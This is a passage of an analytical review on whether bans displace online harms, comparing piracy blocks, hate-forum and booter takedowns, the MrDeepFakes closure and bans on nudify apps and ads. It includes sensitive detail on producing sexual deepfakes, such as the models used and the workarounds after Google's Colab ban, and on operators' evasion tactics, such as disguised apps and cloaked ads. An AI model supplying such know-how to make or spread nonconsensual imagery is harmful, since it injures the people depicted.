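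Piracy provides the clearest comparison between blocking one site and blocking many. British courts ordered internet providers to block one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013, and 53 in 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. Its users made more visits to other piracy sites and to VPN services, which can get around a block. They also found that after the block on 53 sites, people who had used those sites pirated less and increased their use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12 percent.

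*Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) used monthly records from more than 50,000 British internet users to study the 2014 block. An earlier version discloses that the research programme receives gifts from the film industry's trade association, which had no editorial control. It is somewhat reassuring that the researchers also published their finding that the 2012 block failed.

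The table puts the cases side by side. "Elsewhere" means wherever the researchers looked, which in some cases was nowhere beyond the platform itself.

| Ban | Loss at the source | Gain elsewhere | Duration | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, two hate forums, 2015 | Both forums closed; 19–21% of members stopped using Reddit (10–16% of matched users) | No rise in hate words in other Reddit forums; activity on other sites unmeasured | Lasted to the end of 2015, 5 to 6½ months | Hate words down 81–91% among members who stayed |
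| r/Incels, 2017 | Forum closed | New site had about as many posts from 87% fewer people | 120 days of data | No significant change in toxicity |
| r/The_Donald, 2020 | Posting almost stopped | New site had 10% fewer posts from 52% fewer people | 120 days of data | Toxic share up 42% at the move, in posts about favourite targets |
| Facebook, leaders of hate organisations | Audience saw about 10% fewer hateful posts | Other platforms unmeasured | 44 and 73 days of data | Closest followers worse at first, then better |
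| Parler, 2021 | Daily use down 7.4 points (computers) and 17.6 (phones) | Use of other fringe networks up 10.9 and 15.9 points | Parler returned after six weeks | Content unmeasured |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Posts, users and visits down by about half | Brief move to Telegram; no significant rise at main rival | Activity later recovered for a time | Newcomers more toxic for two weeks |
| Booters, December 2022 | 23 of 48 closed for good; the rest lost 80–90% of traffic | Attacks returned to earlier levels | About six weeks | More users feared arrest |
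| Booters, May 2023 | All 11 reopened | No significant change in attacks | No lasting effect | Little |
| US sex advertising, 2018 | Two leading sites closed | Ads recovered across more sites, mostly abroad | No permanent fall in ads | No effect on arrests or violence |
| Piracy, one site, 2012 | Main site blocked | More visits to other piracy sites and VPNs | — | No increase in legal use |
| Piracy, 53 sites, 2014 | Piracy fell | Legal subscription use up 7–12% | — | Some users switched to legal services |

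### What the larger reductions had in common

These bans differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a single feature, but some patterns recur. The best supported is that broader bans work better, because the piracy blocks used the same method in the same country and differed mainly in how many sites they covered, though legal streaming may also have become more attractive between 2012 and 2014. Danaher and colleagues attribute the success of the broader blocks to the effort of finding a new site and learning to use it. Users who lose one site probably know another, but many have to find and learn a new one when 53 are blocked.

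How easily people can find what is left after a ban seems to matter more than the share of the market the ban removes. Backpage and the personal ads on Craigslist dominated their market, and the first booter operation removed half of all booters, yet activity recovered in both cases. It may also help that internet providers can block a site wherever its owner lives. American authorities could close Backpage but had no similar power over its foreign successors.

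The evidence on repeated enforcement is mixed. It worked for Reddit, which could close replacement forums before they grew because they appeared on its own platform. The police had no such control over booters, and the operators learned from the first operation. The typical operator who registered a new address took eight hours to get a site running on it in December 2022, but only two in May 2023. But the second operation was much smaller than the first, so its failure doesn't prove that a sustained campaign would fail. The campaign against Kiwi Farms lost momentum within weeks, while the forum's owner kept working and eventually set up his own hosting company.

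His persistence suggests that leaders matter. Facebook removed hundreds of organisers at once, which left their audience with nobody to direct it. The leaders of r/The_Donald had time to prepare, because Reddit restricted the forum's visibility in June 2019, eight months before it stopped most members from posting. Moderators used those months to build a backup site and advertise it at the top of the forum. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend acting early, before a community is large enough to support its own site. Vu and colleagues doubt that a series of orders against suppliers will do much unless somebody also arrests or deters the people who keep the site running.

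Members' attachment to one another may also matter. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared two banned Reddit communities. Members of the conspiracy theory community were much more likely to recreate their old network of contacts on the next platform.

In several of these cases, the less committed users dropped out. Facebook's removals most clearly affected people who had paid the leaders little attention. Most of the incels who had posted on Reddit never posted on the new site. Three-quarters of the internet addresses used to visit the seized booters were used to visit only one of them, which suggests that many customers knew of no other. Parler is a reason not to rely on this pattern, since its users found alternatives even though three minutes on the site in a month was enough to count as a user.

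Losing casual users also reduces a forum's audience more than its output. The most active 9 percent of Kiwi Farms members had written about 80 percent of its posts. Such a forum could lose 90 percent of its members and still produce most of its material, as r/Incels nearly did.

One of the cheapest successes was an advertising campaign that closed no services. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on advertisements warning people in the country who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues review, attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. Many booter customers had thought the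 attacks were legal, so the warning gave them new information. It would presumably do less to deter people who already know that they are breaking the law.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A hate forum has little value to a member if nobody else uses it. When it closes, members have to agree on a new meeting place, and each person who doesn't move there makes it less attractive to the rest. An image generator works just as well without other users, so someone who loses a nudify site needs only one working replacement. The results for r/Incels and Kiwi Farms therefore probably overstate how much banning a generator would reduce its use.

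This problem doesn't affect the results for booters, because a customer can buy an attack without belonging to any community. But a booter has to keep servers running and its customers have to return for every attack, so the police can repeatedly interrupt the service. Nobody can do that to a model that has already been downloaded. If most customers had owned a copy of the booter's software and the machines to run it, seizing web addresses would probably have achieved even less.

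The booter results may also understate how well a ban on nudify tools would work. Booters recovered in a market where the product was simple and several suppliers remained. If a ban reached most of the easy nudify tools at once, running a model at home would be a bigger step than switching booters. The piracy results suggest that such a step would stop some people, although pirates could turn to legal services.

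The studies of hate speech also offer little guidance on whether the fake nudes that remain after a ban would be worse. Software can score a post for toxicity, but assessing fake nudes would require knowing whether the people still making them target private individuals more often, make more extreme images, or send them to people the victims know.

However, some people ask others to make fakes for them, and makers may want customers, advice or applause. These exchanges depend on a meeting place, so closing a deepfake forum such as MrDeepFakes should resemble closing other communities more than losing a generator does. The resemblance will weaken as the tools improve, because people who can make a convincing fake in one click no longer need to ask a forum for one.

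## Deepfake forums after the Reddit ban and the MrDeepFakes closure

The Reddit forum r/deepfakes lasted about two months. Its members put the faces of famous women into pornographic videos and taught each other how, and journalists had noticed by December 2017. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, around the time that Twitter and Discord removed similar communities. MrDeepFakes, a privately owned website with a video library and a discussion forum, opened eight days after the Reddit ban.

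*Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) compared activity on r/deepfakes and the MrDeepFakes forum. Reddit's r/deepfakes received about 7,600 posts in January 2018, its peak month. The MrDeepFakes forum averaged 725 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, or 9.5 percent of that peak, and its busiest month had 953. The comparison leaves out Reddit posts that disappeared before an archive could copy them, so the true percentage was probably lower.

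The January 2018 peak is a poor estimate of how active the Reddit forum would have been without the ban, so 9.5 percent shouldn't be read as a displacement ratio. That reading would make the ban look more successful than almost any closure of a hate forum. Press coverage was intense that month, and some of the curiosity might have faded without a ban, but the forum was only weeks old and might have kept growing. The comparison also leaves out posts on 4chan, 8chan, Voat, Telegram and Discord, where deepfake communities also gathered, according to Ding and colleagues. Still, members of MrDeepFakes thought the bans had hurt them. One wrote in August 2018 that the community had "lost a lot of its members" and might not survive another blow.

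The trade in commissioned videos grew even though forum discussion shrank. Timmerman and colleagues found 14 posts on r/deepfakes that offered money for a deepfake, about seven a month. In August 2021 alone, MrDeepFakes members opened 70 threads with paid requests. Nearly all the requests on the site were for pornography.

Timmerman and colleagues attribute part of this to the breadth of the ban. Technical questions were the largest topic on both forums, and some people asking them wanted to make film effects or jokes. After the bans, members distrusted every mainstream platform and expected even harmless deepfake groups to disappear, so people who wanted to learn the technique went to a pornography site that also ran a marketplace. The argument is plausible, because an independent site can organise payments in ways that a Reddit forum can't. But paid requests might have grown on Reddit too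 as more people heard about the technology, and there is no comparison group to show whether the ban made the difference.

### What MrDeepFakes became

MrDeepFakes had little activity in its first few years, then grew quickly from 2021, when Google searches for deepfakes also rose. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public data in October and November 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. By then the site held 42,986 videos of 3,803 people. The videos had more than 1.5 billion views in total, with a median of 14,300 views per video.

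The forum had about 611,000 public profiles, but only 1,880 users had uploaded a video, and 657 of them had uploaded more than 95 percent of all the videos. Buyers could commission a video of a particular woman for an average of $87.50.

Making a deepfake was difficult enough that creators could charge for it. Experienced members recommended collecting between 3,000 and 15,000 images of the target's face, and the software was complicated and needed a powerful graphics card. People also used MrDeepFakes to learn how to make deepfakes, as well as to watch and buy them. In the sections about sexual videos, half of all threads were requests for technical help. Four out of five question threads received a reply, typically within three and a half hours, and people who had joined in the previous 45 days started 39 percent of them.

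Google made deepfakes harder to produce in May 2022, when it banned people from training them on Colab, a cloud computing service that many forum members had used for free. Members soon reported interruptions. Some found ways around the ban, while others considered paying another provider or buying their own hardware. Based on forum conversations rather than counts, Han and colleagues judge that such bans don't stop determined producers but do raise their costs, which may turn away people with less money or skill.

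MrDeepFakes allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, defined as people with at least 100,000 Instagram followers or a comparable audience elsewhere, but users did not always follow this rule. Han and colleagues looked up 1,942 of the people who appeared most often and found that 271 fell far short of the threshold, including 29 with no online presence at all. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, most of them barely known. One buyer asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, and reported within a week that a seller had delivered it.

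### The closure in May 2025

On 5 May 2025, MrDeepFakes displayed a notice in place of its videos, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and that data loss made it impossible to continue, according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). One week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. By the time it closed, the site had more than 650,000 users and two billion views, according to CBC News figures cited in Patriquin's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* (2025).

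Nobody outside the site seems to know which provider withdrew or why, as 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* noted at the time. The provider may have been worried about the new law. The investigative outlet Bellingcat (2025) offered another explanation. Working with Danish and Canadian journalists, it had identified a Canadian pharmacist as a major figure behind the site, which shut down soon after the journalists asked him for comment.

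Whether the result can be repeated depends on why MrDeepFakes closed. If a supplier acted alone, pressure on suppliers can close a site of this size. If the operator gave up because reporters had found him, the closure is more like an arrest, and pressure on suppliers alone might have sent him looking for a new host, as it did with the owner of Kiwi Farms.

### Three websites over 48 weeks

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for the displaced activity on three other websites between November 2024 and September 2025. They withhold two of the names to avoid sending visitors there. Website A, a forum for sexual material, has 2.7 million registered users. Its section for fakes and AI images has rules like those of MrDeepFakes, which allow posts only of adults with some degree of fame. Website B is an older image site where users sort their posts by tag. The third is a 4chan board where people ask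 strangers to find or make sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 percent asked for synthetic NCII.

Each website also has sections for other kinds of pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used these to build a synthetic control, a weighted average of those sections that estimates what would have happened without the event. They dated the event to the House vote on 28 April, with 25 weeks before it and 23 after. A "newly active" contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months.

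| Website and section | Measure | Average weekly gap after the event | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
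| B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

In five of the seven rows, activity diverged from its counterfactual more than in any comparison section, relative to how closely the two had matched earlier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure displaced activity without suppressing it. In places they go further and write that the Act caused the increases.

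The two null results, both from Website B, weaken the finding there. The "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like somebody else, is the closest match to synthetic NCII, and its use hardly changed. The "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI, including pictures of people who don't exist, so some or even most of the 103 additional posts a week could be images with no victim. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also say they can't rule out that users kept posting fakes of real women but stopped using the tags that would draw attention to them.

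The timing on Website B also fits poorly with displacement from MrDeepFakes. Posts with the AI tag dipped slightly after MrDeepFakes closed and rose sharply only from the middle of June, six weeks after the closure. People who had lost their usual site would presumably have looked for another one sooner. The number of new contributors did rise at once, but only by 11 a week.

On Website A, the increase began too early for the closure of MrDeepFakes to have started it. Posting began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, when MrDeepFakes was still running and had announced nothing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to assess their illegal content by 16 March. When they moved the start date back to that day, the average gap hardly changed,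 at 763 posts a week. But the ratio of the synthetic control's error after the start date to its error before it rose from 79 to 635, presumably mostly because the earlier weeks now fitted much better. This suggests that the increase began in March and was still going on when MrDeepFakes closed.

Anticipation of the law is an odd explanation for the rise in posting on Website A, because a law that punishes people for posting these images should reduce posting. Posting there could still have risen if users left sites they expected to obey the law and moved to Website A, which apparently ignores removal requests. In that case, posting should have fallen elsewhere in March and April, but nobody has measured such a fall.

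The growth of Website A's section for fakes may have a simpler explanation than the closure of MrDeepFakes. The section received 75,297 of its 104,418 total posts in the year to September 2025, and about 90 percent of everyone who had ever contributed did so in that year. A section that had only just become popular was likely to outgrow established ones even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. Better image generators would have the same effect. The synthetic control also had less than six months of data for estimating existing trends.

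The 4chan result has a different problem, which is that the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote. The comparison boards went down too, so the outage doesn't necessarily bias the result, but it would if people who wanted fakes returned more readily than the users of other boards. The request board was below its synthetic control before the outage and above it once both had recovered, in the second half of May. The p-value of 0.100 was also the lowest possible with only ten boards.

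### How much of the increase could have moved from MrDeepFakes

If users keep the same habits, closing a site can't displace more activity than the site had. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. That average is a little low because the count comes from Han and colleagues, who stopped collecting data in November 2023, when the site had existed for five years and nine months. The average over that shorter period is about 160 posts a week.

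The rate may have been higher towards the end. OECD's *Notorious AI-Powered Deepfake Porn Site Shuts Down* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports a library of more than 55,000 videos. The site had therefore added at least 12,000 since Han and colleagues counted, or about 155 a week after deletions. Even if all 42,986 videos in their count had been uploaded since the start of 2021, the average up to November 2023 would have been under 300 a week.

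Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, and the 4chan board gained 3,294. If each MrDeepFakes upload had become one post on Website A, migration would explain less than half of the increase there on the most generous assumption, and about a fifth on the more likely one. The figures for people point the same way. Website A gained 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, about 2,560 in total, whereas only 1,880 people had uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by the end of 2023. (Some of the 2,560 may be the same person returning after two quiet months.)

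The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the units differ. A post on Website A may be a single picture or a link, and one on 4chan may be a line of text, whereas an upload to MrDeepFakes was a finished video. Someone who used to upload one video a week might make ten posts instead. People who had only watched videos on MrDeepFakes might also have started sharing their saved copies once the library was gone. This sharing would be real displacement, and it could exceed the old rate of uploads for a while, though it should fade as the archive reappeared. The simplest reading is still that most of the increase would have happened even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

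The study is therefore weak evidence that users moved in large numbers. It is better evidence against the idea that losing the largest site, just as Congress was making publication a crime, deterred many people from posting. If many had stopped, posting on at least one of these websites should have fallen below its counterfactual, and the only sign of that is a shortfall of 65 posts a week under "Celebrities". The study could still have missed a moderate deterrent effect, because the law may have discouraged some users of these websites while others arrived from MrDeepFakes, and the design measures only the combined effect.

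Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't measure viewing, but they expect the audience to have grown along with the requests. But the closure took the old videos offline as well as stopping new ones. Total views rose from 1.5 billion in November 2023 to about two billion when the site closed, or roughly 6.5 million a week. Some of those viewers will have found the same clips elsewhere. Others had probably come across the site without much effort, because it was large and well known, and didn't look for another. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* similarly counts the closure as progress against the spread of these images, in a year when making them stayed as easy as ever.

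In June 2026, American authorities seized the domains of two celebrity-deepfake sites, and French police arrested a man accused of running one of them. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on that site, which drew four million views a month. The site depicted more people than MrDeepFakes had in 2023 but drew about a seventh of the audience MrDeepFakes had near its end, though the two view counts may not be comparable. This is only one site, but it suggests that a large supply of deepfakes can survive a closure without keeping all of its viewers.

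### Who appears on the 4chan board, and who makes the images

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers the same 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026, nine months after MrDeepFakes closed. The researchers collected 80,366 posts, or about 13,700 a week. The board had averaged roughly 10,000 a week in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data, so the increase had apparently not faded, though the two teams collected posts differently.

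Cui and colleagues used one automatic filter to keep only sexual images, another to identify those that a generator had produced from scratch, and a third to identify real photographs in which AI had removed the clothes. They treated all the videos as synthetic after checking 200 by hand and finding that more than 98 percent were. This left 15,902 images and 8,203 videos. They then used a language model to identify which ones showed celebrities and a second model to check the answers.

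By this count, 55.8 percent of all items and 60.3 percent of videos showed people who were not celebrities. The classifier was right for 88 of 100 test images. If all its errors ran in one direction, the true share for all items could be as low as about 44 percent or as high as about 68 percent. Even at the low end, a very large number of the victims were private individuals. The definition of a celebrity was also broad. It included anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform, a tenth of what MrDeepFakes required on Instagram.

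Requests involve private individuals more often than the finished images do. Of 16,876 requests, 74.7 percent targeted people who were not famous. In the sample that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read, posters often described the person as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8 percent with 4.7 percent in earlier research and describe a shift from celebrities to ordinary people. Some of the difference must come from the choice of website, because the 4chan board has never banned fakes of private individuals, while MrDeepFakes did, though it enforced the ban loosely. A study of the board in 2022 might also have found many fakes of classmates, made by editing photographs by hand.

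Changes in technology give a better reason to believe that targets have shifted from celebrities toward other people. The face-swapping programs on MrDeepFakes worked best with thousands of images of the target, which were rarely available for anyone but celebrities. Newer models can work from one photograph. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each item. The detector attributed 42.4 percent of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL, and 15.3 percent to Flux, another open-weight family. It attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model that can animate a single picture. SDXL was twice as common in images of celebrities as in images of other people, probably because users share adapters for particular famous women. Such adapters, including many that model hubs have deleted, have to be trained on multiple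 photographs. Wan doesn't require an adapter, and its share was high for both groups.

Most people on the board can't or don't make images themselves. They post a photograph and wait for a "wizard", the board's word for someone with the skill and equipment to make one. Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6 percent of requests with a result. The real figure is probably higher, since the matching relied on face recognition and missed private replies, but demand still seems to far exceed what the producers can meet.

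A few producers account for a large share of the board's activity. Nine in ten posts are anonymous, so Cui and colleagues could follow only people who used a name. They found 61 who had each posted at least five items. This group made 20.7 percent of everything on the board, and its most productive member made 780 items in six weeks. Members of the group opened the five threads that attracted the most requests, and requests peaked when the most productive member started a new thread. Seventeen also gave technical advice, which could turn requesters into producers.

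Cui and colleagues conclude that this core keeps the whole community going. That may be right, but anonymous posters made the other four-fifths of the material, and those posters could be thousands of occasional users or a few dozen regulars who don't sign their work. The peaks in requests are also ambiguous, because people who would have asked elsewhere on the board may instead gather wherever a known producer is taking orders.

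### From a celebrity site to a request board

No study has followed individual users from MrDeepFakes to a board like this one, so nobody knows how many producers moved. Any who went to Website A, whose rules also require the people depicted to have some fame, would presumably have kept making the same kind of video. Any who went to the 4chan board would have found three times as many requests for private individuals as for celebrities, with most requests of both kinds unanswered. Some producers there accept only requests for people who aren't famous, and some ask for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester before choosing a request.

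The total number of fakes could then stay the same while the victims changed. A private individual's image would normally reach fewer people. Cui and colleagues found fakes of one celebrity in 38 threads, whereas images of other people rarely left the thread where they first appeared. 4chan also deletes its threads within days. But the person who asked for a private individual's image usually knows her, and he can keep a copy and send it to others who know her.

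To see whether that is worse, suppose the median MrDeepFakes video, with 14,300 views by strangers, is replaced by an image that 300 strangers and five acquaintances see. If every view by a stranger did equal harm, the image would be worse only if each acquaintance's view did more harm than 2,800 views by strangers. The real threshold is probably lower, because harm probably doesn't rise in proportion to the number of strangers' views. An actress whose fake has 10,000 views may not be much worse off at 14,000. A private individual also has no publicist or lawyer, and she may not learn that the image exists until somebody uses it against her.

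But producers are scarce, and each request takes them time, so each producer who quits leaves many requests unmet. Closing the places where skilled people gain customers and a reputation could therefore protect private individuals even if the requests kept coming. Han and colleagues report that one MrDeepFakes staff member, asked in 2024 about a possible federal ban, replied that he "could finally do something else with my life". He had the skills that requesters lack, but his quitting would not protect a woman whose classmate can get the same result from a website for a few cents.

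## Bans on nudify apps and websites

Sellers on MrDeepFakes charged an average of $87.50 for a commissioned video. According to ISD, nudify websites typically charge 10 to 50 cents an image after a few free ones. Customers buy credits in bundles or subscribe for $10 to $20 a month.

The image generator is the hardest part of a nudify business for outsiders to take away. ISD found that operators typically build on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two popular sites send customers' photos to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the other things an operator needs come from companies that can stop supplying them.

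| Supplier | What a ban takes away | What operators use instead |
|---|---|---|
| App store | The listing, and with it new downloads | A website, or an app that looks harmless |
| Advertising network | Paid access to new customers | Vaguer advertisements from new accounts; affiliates who work for commission |
| Payment company | Ordinary card payments | Cryptocurrency, or the in-app currency of the messaging service Telegram |
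| Host or domain registrar | The site, until it moves | Another supplier or another domain |
| Sign-in service | One-click login | The site's own login form |

How much a ban hurts a nudify operator depends on how many customers the operator loses while switching to a replacement, and hardly any studies have measured that. Most count sites, apps, advertisements or visits.

### Traffic counts from different lists

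In September 2023 Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted 24 million unique visitors to the websites of 34 providers. A 2025 analysis of 85 sites, led by Lakatos for Indicator, a publication about online deception, put their traffic at 18.5 million visitors a month. The 181 sites that ISD examined had 40.1 million a month the following winter. The lists of sites differ too much for these figures to show whether traffic rose or fell.

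| Count | Period | Sites | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | September 2023 | 34 | 24 million unique visitors |
| Lakatos | 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | More than 10 million visits |
| ISD, all sites | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |
| ISD, top ten | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | About 54 million visits |
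| Mantzarlis | October 2026 | 10 | More than 38 million visits |

ISD included face-swapping, clothes-changing and photo-editing sites that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors presumably had innocent purposes. The most popular site it counted had 9 million visitors a month, so leaving it out would have cut the total by more than a fifth. The totals also count someone who visits three sites as three visitors. All of ISD's figures are estimates by the analytics company Similarweb, which had no data for 21 of the sites.

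The top-ten lists are also hard to compare. Traffic nearly quadrupled between Indicator's October 2025 and October 2026 lists, but it fell by about 29 percent between ISD's winter list and Indicator's October 2026 list. Indicator doesn't say that its two lists contain the same sites. A list of the most popular sites also drops any site that has collapsed and replaces it with one that has grown, so it is a poor way to detect a successful ban.

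In the best available comparison, Indicator tracked a fixed group of ten leading nudify sites and found that visits rose by 4 percent in the six months to October 2025. During that period, MrDeepFakes closed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, and Meta sued a company that had advertised nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. These events did not produce a large fall in visits, though they may have slowed their growth.

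The small overall change hides larger shifts in traffic between sites. One of the best-known nudifiers received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If its spring traffic was close to that average, it gained about a million visits while the whole group gained about 400,000, so the other nine together lost around 600,000. Someone who studied only those nine might have attributed the loss to a ban.

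### App stores

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. ISD reports that the stores then deleted most of them. ISD still found many such apps in March but none in June.

The group's next test suggests how the June searches could have found nothing while apps remained. For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), researchers opened two accounts in each store for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, one with parental controls and one without. They tried 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist. Both stores blocked four of the most explicit terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. The remaining searches, for terms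 such as face swaps and video generators, led to 135 apps that could undress the person in a photo or put her into pornography.

If the stores had already blocked the explicit terms by June, ISD would have found nothing even if many apps remained. Blocking a search term may still do some good, because a teenager who types the obvious word and gets no results may not think of another. Parental controls did little to help because both stores let developers rate their own apps, and many of the 135 apps had ratings that made them available to children.

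Displacement, with banned apps returning under blander names, is unlikely to be the main reason the number of apps rose from about 100 in January to 135 in October. The apps found in January had 705 million downloads between them, and those found in October had 5.5 billion, an average of about 41 million each. An app launched in the spring to replace a deleted one is unlikely to have reached that number by autumn. Most of the downloads must belong to established apps, many of whose users probably never tried to undress anyone. However, a few very popular apps could account for nearly all the downloads, so many of the smaller apps may still have been replacements.

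Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, show that many ordinary apps can also make fake nude images. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores for face-swapping apps and found 420, of which 155 worked and let users combine any two pictures. They then tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using AI-generated images of men and women with light and dark skin. Seventy percent of the apps had no technical safeguard against this, including 80 percent of those in Apple's store and 59 percent of those in Google's.

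No developer described their app as a nudify app. Searching descriptions for suspicious words would therefore have missed all of them, but a reviewer with two test images could have identified the unsafe ones in minutes. The other 30 percent blocked the test images, which suggests that an ordinary app developer can add a filter. Daffalla and colleagues want stores and legislators to require one.

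These apps are better evidence of weak enforcement than of displacement, since most of them presumably had this ability before anyone deleted a nudify app. But they do make displacement easier, because someone who can no longer find an app advertised for undressing people can get a similar result from one advertised for making funny pictures of friends, if they discover that it has no filter.

In November, WIRED and the nonprofit AI Forensics exposed a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains that looks like an operator's response to bans. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) summarises their investigation. The apps and sites posed as pet-portrait makers, language tutors or workout coaches, but under certain conditions they loaded a sexual deepfake generator. The explicit version apparently appeared to people who had arrived through one of the operator's advertisements,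 so a reviewer who opened the app in the normal way would have seen nothing wrong.

The first of these apps appeared in late 2025. Registrations of new app websites surged in spring 2026, at one point reaching about 30 a week. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the stores' deletions in January, but the operator had started earlier and may simply have been expanding. By September, 27 of the apps were live in Google's store, with more than 350,000 downloads in total, or about 13,000 each. The apps in the January investigation had averaged nearly seven million downloads. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier apps had more time and some had other uses. Still, the difference suggests that disguise greatly reduces an app's reach, since customers browsing the store can't recognise a disguised nudify app any more than reviewers can.

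Apple changed its rules in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. It explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and tightened its rule against hidden features. Nudify apps were already against its policies, so the new wording matters mainly if Apple checks apps again after approving them. Apple removed 19 apps in the disguised network when WIRED asked about them. Google had removed most of the network's apps from its own store before WIRED made contact.

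The Tech Transparency Project found that nudify apps removed from app stores still worked on phones where its researchers had already installed them. Removal therefore stops new users from downloading an app from the store, but existing users can keep using it unless the store also disables installed copies or the operator's server goes offline.

### Advertising and affiliates

Meta forbids advertisements for nudify tools, and in June 2025 it filed a lawsuit meant to show that it would enforce the rule. From 10 September that year, Indicator found at least 9,156 more advertisements for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram, bringing its count for the year to more than 25,000. Operators had opened new accounts faster than Meta closed the old ones. This is not displacement in the criminological sense, because the advertisements reappeared on the platform that had banned them.

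*(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, by Patane of Graphika, describes how operators adapted between August 2025 and March 2026. Graphika found four networks of Facebook pages that existed mainly to run nudify advertisements. In one case, 20 pages promoted ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to identical sites. The wording also became vaguer. Advertisements that might once have promised to undress someone now offered "spicy" or "naughty" videos, with a blurred or partly covered picture of a woman.

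Vaguer wording in an advertisement could lose the operator some customers who don't understand the offer. But it could also attract people who would never have searched for a nudify tool, which would make the adapted advertisement more harmful than the original. Only the operators have the sales figures needed to decide between these possibilities.

Banning one advertiser may achieve little. Meta says it barred the company behind the disguised apps in 2025, after the company ignored a legal demand to stop. In 2026, AI Forensics still linked tens of thousands of explicit advertisements, placed under false names, to the network. After WIRED gave Meta the list of domains, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts (nearly 30 per domain) and 15,000 pages connected to them, and blocked 209 apps from advertising. This went much further than the original ban, but WIRED was still seeing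 similar advertisements when it finished its report.

Even perfect enforcement of platform bans on advertisements and links would directly remove only a small share of visits to nudify websites. Display advertising brought 2.7 percent of visits to ISD's top ten sites, and links on social media brought 3.6 percent. The disguised apps are probably far more vulnerable, because they seem to need advertisements to reveal what they do. If Meta could keep those advertisements off its services, almost everyone who opened many of these apps would think they only made pet portraits.

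Large numbers of promotional posts don't necessarily bring many customers. Patane found about 45,000 apparently automated accounts on X that promoted a single nudifier more than 74,000 times in eleven months. In the sample he examined closely, hardly anyone responded to the posts. ISD found that promotional posts with video drew 42 times as much engagement as those with only text, and one drew more than 33,500 reactions. Removing a few popular videos might therefore reduce reach more than removing thousands of automated posts.

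Operators also pay affiliates to advertise for them, with a commission on sales to customers who arrive through an affiliate's link. One large site offers up to 40 percent of the revenue. Its operators say they have paid out $2.6 million, which Patane could not verify. If the figure is accurate, affiliates have brought in at least $6.5 million in sales for that site. Links from other websites, including affiliates' links, accounted for 16 percent of visits to ISD's top ten, six times the share from display advertising.

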